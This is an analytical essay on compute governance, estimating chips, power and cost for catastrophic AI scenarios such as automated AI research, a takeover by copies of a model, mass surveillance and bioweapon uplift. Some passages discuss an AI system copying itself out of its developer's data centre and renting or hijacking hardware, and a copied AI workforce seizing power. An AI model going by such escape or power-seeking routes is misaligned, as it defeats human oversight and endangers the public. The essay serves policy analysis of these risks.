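# Which Catastrophic AI Scenarios Depend on Large Computing Facilities, and What Compute Governance Can Do About Small and Distributed Models

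## What compute governance is and why it looks to large facilities

Compute governance is the attempt to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence by controlling the computing power it depends on. "Compute" refers both to the hardware and to the number of operations it performs. The controls include limits on the sale of advanced chips, obligations for companies that rent out chips, and laws that apply once a developer has used more than a set amount of computing to build a model. All of them are based on the observation that the most capable AI models come from large buildings full of specialised chips, and that governments have long experience of finding, inspecting and licensing large buildings. How much protection these controls give depends on the danger, because some imagined catastrophes could not happen without such a building, while others might need one only once, long before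 the harm, or not at all.

### Training and inference

A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets their values. A training program gives the model a piece of text, has it predict the next token (the unit of text a model reads or writes, about three quarters of an English word), and slightly adjusts the parameters to improve the prediction. It does this over trillions of tokens. Inference means running the trained model to get answers or actions from it.

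Engineers measure the size of a training run and the performance of a chip using FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of operations, such as 10^26 FLOP, and a chip's performance is the number it can do per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, the chip's performance is the car's speed.

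Two rules of thumb cover most of the arithmetic. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, derive them as follows. When a model processes a token it performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training adds a second pass, which runs backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much as the first. Two plus four makes six:

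training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens read or written

Many large models send each token through only a small fraction of their parameters, and only these "active" parameters count. The rules also leave out some work that grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues compared the short formula (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) with a detailed count (4.06 × 10^25) for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose design is public. They differed by about 6%. The gap would be wider for a model that mostly processed very long documents.

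Training a model with 300 billion active parameters on 56 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP (6 × 3 × 10^11 × 5.6 × 10^13). The number of chips this requires is usually calculated for NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip so widely used as a reference that analysts express mixed hardware in "H100-equivalents". NVIDIA lists its speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half the parameters. Without skipping, the speed is about 989 trillion. No training run keeps its chips busy all the time, and Erben and colleagues put the usual range at 20% to 60% of peak speed, with runs lasting two to four months. At 40% of peak for 100 days, this model would need about 29,000 H100s.

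The number of chips largely determines how much electricity a facility needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites a draw of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s. At that rate, 29,000 chips would draw 37 megawatts, or about 40 with some allowance for networking and storage, not counting cooling.

Generating a million tokens with the finished model, roughly ten novels' worth of text, takes 2 × 3 × 10^11 × 10^6, or 6 × 10^17 FLOP. One H100 running at the same 40% of peak can do this in about 25 minutes. At the early-2024 cloud price that Sastry and colleagues used, about $5.60 per chip per hour, the training run costs some $390 million and the million tokens cost a little over two dollars.

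One H100 could not run the model in this example alone, because the chip has only 80 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits each, the 300 billion active parameters take up 600 gigabytes. Eight chips would barely hold them, and a model that uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time must still store the rest. Sastry and colleagues guessed that a single copy of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) needs "perhaps only a few dozen chips", and this example supports their guess.

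Each use of a model takes little compute, but the total can be enormous. The two formulas imply that running a model takes more compute than training it once the model has handled three times as many tokens as it saw in training. In the example, this is 168 trillion tokens, which a service with a billion users reaches when they average about 168,000 tokens each, roughly the length of a long novel. Estimates of inference's actual share vary by company. The older figures that Sastry and colleagues collected from cloud and chip companies range from 60% of machine-learning work at Google to 90% at Amazon's cloud business. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference.

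### Why compute looked governable

The standard case for compute governance is a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and several universities and institutes. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which anyone can copy easily, but chips are physical objects. The paper argues that this gives compute four properties that the other ingredients lack: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and it comes from a concentrated supply chain.

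Detectability was the most obvious of the four in 2024, when a large AI supercomputer drew tens of megawatts and filled a building the size of several football fields. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site it tracks, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the 800 megawatts the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch's analysts find these sites through company announcements, building permits and satellite images, and can often infer a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. They estimate that their figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

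This is good evidence that outsiders can find the largest sites, but weaker evidence that they could find the training run in the example. That run needs around 40 megawatts, and Epoch AI warns that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that satellite pictures don't show what the chips are doing, and that someone might put a data centre underground. As the largest sites grow, they become easier to spot, but a given training run inside them takes less time and is much easier to overlook. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and it projects that several sites will have around a million H100-equivalents in late 2026. A site of that size could finish the 10^26 run in about three days if it worked on nothing else.

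Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Two customers cannot use the same processor at once, and a cloud company can cut either of them off. Nobody can withhold a published algorithm or the parameters of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

Compute is also easy to quantify, unlike the talent of a research team. Inspectors can count chips, and manufacturers publish each chip's speed. An outsider can estimate the compute used in a training run from the hardware (chips × peak speed × time × share of peak achieved) or from the model (the factor-of-six rule). Erben and colleagues report that the two methods typically agree, and differ by at most a factor of two, even when the estimator has to guess some inputs.

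The supply chain may be the strongest of the four. In 2024 TSMC of Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands knew how to build, and NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, almost all of the computing power behind notable AI models still comes from chips made at a single foundry in Taiwan. Sastry and colleagues estimate that advanced AI chips were only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. A government can therefore, in principle, control them without restricting ordinary computing.

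The case for focusing on large facilities depends on dangerous models needing large amounts of compute, at least when they are first developed. Heim and Pilz argue in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that the biggest spenders on compute will usually discover a dangerous capability first, even though smaller developers can reproduce it later for less. On this view, overseeing a few large developers provides time before others reach the same capability, but was never meant to control that capability permanently. Sastry and colleagues wrote that compute governance could not reliably reach the hardware needed to build or run a few copies of a specialised, low-compute model. Their example was AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, under a thousandth of the run calculated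 above.

### The controls and the places they apply

Governments have used or considered five main kinds of control. Compute thresholds attach legal duties, such as reporting and safety testing, to any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and was 10^26 FLOP in a 2023 American executive order that President Trump later revoked. Chip export controls forbid the sale of the most powerful AI chips to certain countries, as the United States has done with China since October 2022. Cloud rules cover people who rent chips instead of buying them, chiefly through know-your-customer rules that require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of compute. Cluster registration requires owners to tell the government where their large groups of linked chips are and how powerful they are. The fifth control is over electric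 power, since large data centres need permits and a grid connection, which authorities can delay or refuse.

What such rules cover depends on where they set their thresholds. The 2023 order set its registration threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The 29,000 chips in the example fall well below that, although the model they produce is right at the order's threshold for models.

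*Beyond Training* (2026) describes current compute governance as "a governance of training". That description fits the thresholds, which count only the operations used to train a model, not those used to run it. It fits export controls less well, because they restrict access to chips that could be used for either purpose.

What a control can achieve also depends on where the computing takes place, and there are four settings to keep apart.

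Training clusters are the most visible computing facilities. Tens of thousands of chips train a single model and must constantly exchange results, so developers place them close together and connect them with very fast networks.

Inference data centres need this less. Each copy of a model can serve its own users without exchanging data with the others, so Erben and colleagues note that companies can spread the work efficiently over smaller sites in many places. In practice, training and inference sites overlap. Epoch AI points out that the same data centre may be used for experiments, training and deployment.

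Rented cloud capacity is defined by who controls the machines, and it overlaps with both. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Google and Meta own vast amounts. Renting helps regulators because the cloud provider keeps billing records and can cut off access. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Many other renters and owners used the rest.

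On-premise machines belong to the people who use them. They range from a bank's servers or a university cluster to a personal computer with a good graphics card. No outside company hosts them, and their power use looks like that of any office or house. Sastry and colleagues advised governments to leave consumer hardware out of compute governance altogether, largely to protect privacy.

### Catastrophe, and three questions about it

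Compute controls affect everyone who wants a lot of computing, long before anyone has done harm, and they reduce privacy, restrict trade and concentrate power. For most misuse of AI, such as fraud, courts can punish the offender afterwards. Sastry and colleagues would reserve compute controls for harm so large that nobody could compensate for it, which is a workable definition of "catastrophic", though it sets no number of deaths. The dangers they had in mind include biological weapons, the loss of human control over AI systems and, at the extreme, human extinction.

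Any catastrophic AI scenario involves three amounts of computing: what it takes to create the model, to run one copy, and to run the model at the scale the harm requires. These amounts can differ greatly, and a control that works on one may have no effect on the others.

Creating the example model takes 10^26 FLOP and a facility of about 40 megawatts, but this only has to be done once. Anyone who steals a model's parameters or downloads an open-weight model can skip this step. Altering an existing model is cheap. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single graphics processor.

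Running one copy of a model takes a few dozen data-centre chips at most, and far fewer if the model is small. An authority that watches for large facilities will not notice it. If patiently questioning one copy is enough to help someone design a pathogen, compute controls could have helped only by restricting the original training run or securing the place where the trained model was stored.

Someone who stole a model's parameters would still need many chips, and the electricity to run them, to cause a harm that requires many copies working at once. Suppose the harm requires a million copies of the example model, each writing 20 tokens a second. At 40% of peak speed, they would need about 30,000 H100s, roughly as many as were in the cluster that trained the model. The true number is probably higher, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory when they generate text.

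## Estimates for scenarios that need computing on a large scale

Some AI catastrophes would need a great deal of computing at the time of the harm. AI systems might take over AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. A huge AI workforce might seize power, or hand it to a few people. A state might use AI to watch its whole population, or AI might slowly replace people throughout the economy and government. None of this has happened, so the evidence consists of reasoned estimates rather than measurements. Each estimate multiplies stated assumptions to get a number of chips or a probability. These calculations can show whether a scenario needs a hundred chips or a hundred thousand, and which assumption matters most, but they can't establish that the scenario is likely. Changing one doubtful assumption can also change the result a hundredfold.

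### AI that automates AI research

A "software intelligence explosion" is AI progress that keeps accelerating while the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. AI systems find better algorithms, which make them more capable or let them run on less computing power, and the improved systems then find even better algorithms. The fear is that AI could go from human level to far beyond it in months, before safeguards are ready.

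Part of this loop already exists. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) reports that AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated the same month that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the speed-up, with substantial uncertainty, to AI help with code. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic's supply of chips was presumably growing too, so we can infer little from the doubling about what would happen if that supply stopped growing.

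Whether the loop can sustain itself depends partly on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Economists express this as the returns to research, r. If doubling all the research effort so far also doubles the efficiency of AI software, r is 1, and if efficiency quadruples, r is 2. Above 1, progress accelerates, and below 1 it fizzles out. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, first estimated r by counting published papers, and their central values came out above 1 with very wide error margins. They then used OpenAI's growth since late 2022 instead:

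r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The 1.1 is the yearly growth of software efficiency, the 1.3 is the growth of compute, and the 0.85 is the growth of staff, all in natural logarithms. The weights are the shares of research spending that go to compute and to people. The result is almost at the threshold, but it describes a period in which compute and labour both grew. If AI supplies more and more labour while compute stays fixed, only labour, which makes up a third of the input, grows. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide all their estimates by three, which puts them all below 1.

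### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

The dispute is mainly about that threefold cut. Researchers test ideas by training models with them, which takes many chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so abundant extra thinking would not speed up research enormously.

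Forethought, a research organisation, nevertheless thinks that software progress alone might sustain the acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) begins with the opposing argument in its most exact form, a formula that economists use for production. The speed of progress Y depends on compute K and cognitive labour L:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

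All three are set to 1 for today. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is negative and labour alone grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and Y can never exceed 2^(1/|ρ|). At ρ = 0 there is no ceiling. An estimate for American manufacturing puts ρ at about −0.4, so even infinitely many brilliant AI researchers would make progress only about six times as fast as now. Estimates from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which give ceilings between about 2 and 100.

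Forethought doubts that these numbers carry over to AI research. Economists measured them where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measured the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers surveyed gave a median guess that progress would go six times faster if everyone in a company were as good as its best employee. Forethought also argues that a ceiling below tenfold is hard to believe, given what unlimited talent could do with the same chips, such as design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop failing ones early.

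Forethought's most interesting reply is that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the number of experiments isn't a fixed input. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that efficiency doesn't make these more plentiful. Forethought responds that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

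Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how companies responded when compute became cheaper relative to staff:

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, related to Forethought's parameter by ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. If σ is above 1, labour can substitute for compute and an explosion is possible. Whitfill and Wu find that if σ is below 1, an explosion could happen only if each advance made the next so much easier that human researchers alone would set it off, which they consider fairly implausible. They estimated σ at 2.58, well above 1.

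They then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, dividing research compute by the compute of the company's own training runs. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically no different from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two specifications give different results because they measure the price of compute differently. One uses the price of raw compute, which fell sharply relative to wages. The companies shifted their spending towards compute as it became cheaper, which implies that they were substituting it for labour. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. By that measure, the companies spent a growing share on something that had become more expensive, which implies that they couldn't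 replace it with labour.

The data aren't good enough to show which of these readings is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as final training. An error by the same factor every year wouldn't change the estimate of σ, but a change in the true ratio over the decade would.

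A rival explanation for Forethought's observation that progress never slowed is that training runs kept growing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that this advantage rose from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If most gains behave like this, much of the measured progress came from applying a few old ideas on ever larger clusters, and it would stall once the clusters stopped growing. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, also reports that the algorithms that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. However, Gundlach and colleagues trained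 nothing above 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^23, and better training data, which may explain much of recent progress, need not follow the same pattern.

A more modest disagreement, about how much faster staff would have to work for AI progress to double, might be easier to resolve because it concerns companies as they are now. Anthropic's answer was about ten times the speed-up it had observed, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes to mean roughly 40-fold. Redwood's own guess is about fivefold. In Forethought's formula, with its equal weights, Anthropic's figure implies a ρ near −1 and a ceiling of about twice today's speed, while Redwood's implies a ρ of about −0.35 and a ceiling of about seven times today's speed. Even Redwood's guess gives a lower ceiling than Forethought finds plausible, although small speed-ups are a poor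 guide to enormous ones.

Cunningham and colleagues instead asked how much a better model must raise research productivity for progress to sustain itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and calculate that each extra point must make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. The company's engineers reported a fourfold boost to their productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. Even a fourfold boost would be only about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087). They add that the gain per point has been rising.

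In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gets an intelligence explosion in 49% of simulations. For an explosion to happen in the model, the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it does per unit of compute must both improve fast enough. The value for the share of tasks is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, but the value for research per unit of compute is only 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. The model counts only the compute that runs the AI researchers and leaves out the compute for their experiments, so the 49% figure is not evidence against a bottleneck in compute for experiments.

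The two camps give similar probabilities despite their disagreement. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. A writer for Epoch AI who expects strong bottlenecks gives a very similar outcome about a 15% chance. On present evidence, compute probably does limit the acceleration, but nobody can say whether the limit is three times today's speed or a hundred times.

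Compute thresholds would be a clumsy way to prevent this explosion. They count the operations used to train a single model, so a company could run a thousand experiments of 10^23 FLOP each, 10^26 in total, without any one of them coming near the limit. Export controls and building permits affect only new capacity, whereas the explosion, by definition, runs on chips already in place. A limit on the share of its compute that a company may use for research would fit better, provided it is in force before AI does most of that research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a 15% cap would delay the explosion by about a year.

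Better algorithms are the main threat to such a cap, because the AI researchers would be used to find ways to do more with less compute. Their discoveries would also leak to laboratories with little compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how this can happen when researchers gossip, change jobs or reconstruct a result from public hints. Those laboratories would still have fewer chips to run their own AI researchers.

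### A workforce of copies

An AI system, or a small group that controls one, might gain power by sheer numbers, with copies of a model doing the work of an army of programmers, analysts, propagandists and administrators. The 29,000 H100s that trained the 10^26 FLOP example model can show how many copies that might be. Generating text keeps chips waiting for memory, so assume that they reach only a tenth of their peak speed, about 10^14 operations a second each. Let each copy write 50 tokens a second:

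whole cluster: 29,000 × 10^14 = 2.9 × 10^18 operations a second

one copy: 2 × 3 × 10^11 × 50 = 3 × 10^13 operations a second

2.9 × 10^18 / 3 × 10^13 ≈ 97,000 copies

The earlier estimate of a million copies on about 30,000 chips assumed 40% of peak speed and 20 tokens a second, and the differences in these two assumptions account for the tenfold gap. A "copy" here is a separate stream of work, not a separate installation. A group of 16 chips holding one set of the model's parameters can serve about 53 streams. This is why the first copy may take a few dozen chips, while each additional copy takes about a third of a chip and 400 watts.

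Because copies can run around the clock, 97,000 of them work as many hours as about 400,000 full-time employees. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforces of the leading AI companies will reach the hundreds of thousands within a few years. A cluster of this size, small by late-2026 standards, would already be able to run a workforce that large.

The number of copies the cluster can run depends heavily on how much computing each task takes. Models often do better when they can work longer on a problem. The philosopher Toby Ord has examined what this trend, called inference scaling, means for governance. If each task takes 100 times more inference, the cluster supports about 970 copies, each finishing tasks at the same pace as before, which is roughly the workforce of a medium-sized company. Greater efficiency raises the number. In Whitfill and Wu's model,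 the number of copies is algorithm quality times inference compute, divided by the compute one copy needs, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds as many copies as having ten times the chips.

Nobody knows how many copies a seizure of power would take, or whether the number is the deciding factor. METR (2026) finds that AI agents do better than human researchers when the budget for a problem is small and worse when it is large, which suggests that adding more AI labour currently brings quickly diminishing returns. If a takeover depends on the quality of the model, 970 copies of a better model might be more effective than 97,000 of a worse one.

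Compute controls would be most useful against an outsider. Someone who steals the model's parameters doesn't need to train it, but still needs 29,000 chips to run the full workforce. At the 2024 cloud price of $5.60 per chip-hour, renting them would cost about $3.9 million a day. A cloud company required to know its customers would have good reason to question such a large rental, and could switch the machines off. Controls would be similarly useful against an AI system that copies itself out of its developer's data centre and has to rent or hijack hardware elsewhere.

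Know-your-customer rules would do much less against the people who own the hardware. A company that runs copies on its own chips is nobody's customer, and an AI system that stays inside its developer's data centre has no need to rent chips. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, which makes owners more worrying than renters. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) describes chips that would run only a licensed amount of inference before they needed new permission, so that an authority could stop a model by withholding the licence. This could work against a company. But the authority would also decide who gets an AI workforce, and it could not be trusted with that decision if the government were attempting a coup.

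Export controls are the remaining defence against a foreign state, but they look weak even if strictly enforced. In the strict-enforcement scenario in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), American compute reaches 12 times the Chinese total in 2027. Even if the American total were only three million H100-equivalents, equal to three of the largest sites that Epoch AI expects in late 2026, a twelfth of that would be 250,000 chips, enough for about 830,000 copies. A gap of this size could matter a great deal if the two workforces competed, but it would not stop the weaker state from using its own against its citizens.

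### Surveillance of a whole population

States have long been able to collect more data than they had people to review. *I want the deal that the US government got* quotes a court brief in support of Anthropic that says the United States had about 70 million surveillance cameras in 2018, and the devices and data streams needed to monitor everyone continuously already exist. In The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), the computer scientist David Bader says that profiling millions of Americans from billions of data points used to be computationally impractical and is now trivial.

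An estimate for messages shows how little compute this takes. Assume:

- a country of 340 million people, about the size of the United States
- 10,000 tokens per person per day, a generous allowance for texts, emails, posts and transcripts of calls
- a model with 30 billion active parameters, small enough to fit on one H100
- chips at 40% of peak speed, since a model reads many tokens at once and waits less for memory than when it writes

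The country produces 3.4 × 10^12 tokens a day. At 6 × 10^10 FLOP per token, reading them takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP. One H100 can do 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so this needs about 6,000 chips. If the 300-billion-parameter example model then rereads the most suspicious 1%, that adds 600 chips. All 6,600 would draw about 9 megawatts and cost about $320 million a year to rent at the 2024 price, slightly under a dollar per person.

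For 70 million cameras, at one frame every 20 seconds and 1,000 tokens a frame, the same small model would have to process 3 × 10^14 tokens a day, about 90 times as many as for the messages. This would take around 530,000 chips and more than 700 megawatts. But most frames show nothing of interest, and if simple software in the camera forwarded only one frame in fifty, the requirement would drop to under 11,000 chips.

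All of these figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A model with 3 billion active parameters might be good enough and would need a tenth of the chips, while a model that had to compare each message with a person's whole history would need far more. Accuracy might be a tighter limit than compute. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, the police would have 340,000 innocent people to investigate daily.

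Export controls might therefore prevent a state without its own chip industry from analysing all the footage from every camera. They are unlikely to stop it from reading messages, because 6,600 chips are few enough to smuggle or accumulate slowly. The state could also spread the chips over dozens of ordinary buildings, since each chip can read its own share of the messages without a fast connection to the others. Training thresholds are irrelevant if an open-weight model can read the messages.

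In mass surveillance, the state usually owns the compute, and no licensing office can be expected to refuse its own government, but suppliers can. The Hill reports that Anthropic lost its Defense Department contract in a dispute over the use of its tools for surveillance of Americans. Such a refusal matters less if a small model from elsewhere is good enough. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) proposes that AI developers track mass surveillance as a risk, as they do cyberattacks and biological weapons. Laws on who may collect and search the data look more promising than any control on chips, at least where courts can enforce them.

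### Gradual replacement of people

In the last scenario, which involves no attacker, companies and governments hand over one job after another to AI because it is cheaper or better, until they no longer depend on people as workers, officials or soldiers. Citizens then lose much of the leverage that made rulers listen to them. There is no agreed estimate of how much compute this would take, but the copies calculation gives a rough idea.

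Suppose AI replaces 50 million office workers, and each job keeps one copy of a model running for 40 hours a week. If the work is spread evenly over day and night, it takes 12 million copies, which need about 3.6 million H100s and 5 gigawatts. That is five sites the size of Amazon's at New Carlisle, which would take a few years to build, and companies are already building on this scale. If each task needs 100 times as much inference, the total rises to 360 million chips and about 500 gigawatts, or nearly five hundred such sites, which would mean transforming the whole energy system. Which estimate is closer to the truth depends on how much inference a model needs to do an ordinary job properly, and efficiency gains will lower both.

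Company data show little sign of such replacement so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. They also think AI is more likely to accelerate first at narrow tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding and mathematics, than at the messier work that makes up most of the economy.

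Limiting electric power is the control that would have an effect, by gradually slowing the replacement. Local opposition already has some effect. It stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, by a count that Cunningham and colleagues cite. But residents are objecting to a data centre near their homes, not deciding how much of the economy AI should run, and the project may move elsewhere. A deliberate limit would be harder to impose because no single step looks like a catastrophe. Every purchase of chips is legal and every customer passes an identity check. Revenue from the work AI takes over also funds the next data centre, and governments that tax it have little reason to object.

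The estimates for all four scenarios, in H100s where they concern hardware, compare as follows.

| Scenario | Creating the model | Running one copy | Running it at the scale of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that automates AI research | 10^26 FLOP or more, plus experiments that may take several times as much | A few dozen chips at most | Tens of thousands of chips for the AI researchers, plus an unknown and possibly much larger number for their experiments |
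| A workforce that takes over or serves a small group | 10^26 FLOP, or nothing for someone who steals the parameters | A few dozen chips at most | 29,000 chips and 40 megawatts for 97,000 copies, or for 970 if tasks take 100 times more inference |
| Surveillance of 340 million people | Nothing, if an open-weight model is good enough | One chip | 6,600 chips for messages; 530,000 for all cameras, or under 11,000 with filtering |
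| Replacement of 50 million office workers | 10^26 FLOP or more, repeated for each new generation | A few dozen chips at most | 3.6 million chips and 5 gigawatts, or 100 times as much if tasks take 100 times more inference |

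## Estimates and trials for scenarios in which a few copies of a model suffice

The amount of text a model can produce hardly matters when the harm comes from a piece of knowledge or a single successful act. Someone who wants advice on making a weapon, for example, needs to get it only once. By contrast, a state that spies on a whole population has to process everyone's messages, so the computing it needs grows with the number of people.

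In a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI help sent an average of 23 prompts a day over 39 days. If the model read and wrote 10,000 tokens for each prompt, which is a guess, one participant would have used about 9 million tokens in eight weeks. The 300-billion-parameter example model could process these in under four hours of one H100's computing time, for about $21 at the 2024 price.

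### Advice on biological weapons

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose language model, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Some people worry that such a model could replace the trained biologist a would-be attacker lacks. Researchers call such help "uplift" and measure it by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet.

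AI gives novices a large uplift on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI help raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while expert virologists average about 22%.

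Hong and colleagues tested whether this carries over to a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. In the summer of 2025, the participants spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. The AI group could use the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then offered, with the safety filters switched off.

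Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain the difference on each task. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

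The trial had only nine successes on the core tasks, too few to estimate AI's effect precisely. The margin of error on the main result runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Still, the result is evidence against the most alarming possibility, that a mid-2025 model could turn most novices into competent virologists within two months.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) shows that bad advice held the novices back, as well as a lack of hands-on skill. The team, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reexamined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. The task began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of 60 as having chosen correctly, but many of them had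 ordered both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 took a workable plan into their last attempt, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan despite poor advice may also have been better at laboratory work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a repeat of the trial could well show more uplift.

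Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. The trial's results don't fit this claim well, since 94% of the participants failed to complete the core tasks in a fully equipped laboratory. But they had only 156 hours, and a determined attacker could take much longer.

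### Help for people who are already trained

Most evidence about trained users comes from the AI companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, partly as a precaution, and judges that it has not reached CB-2.

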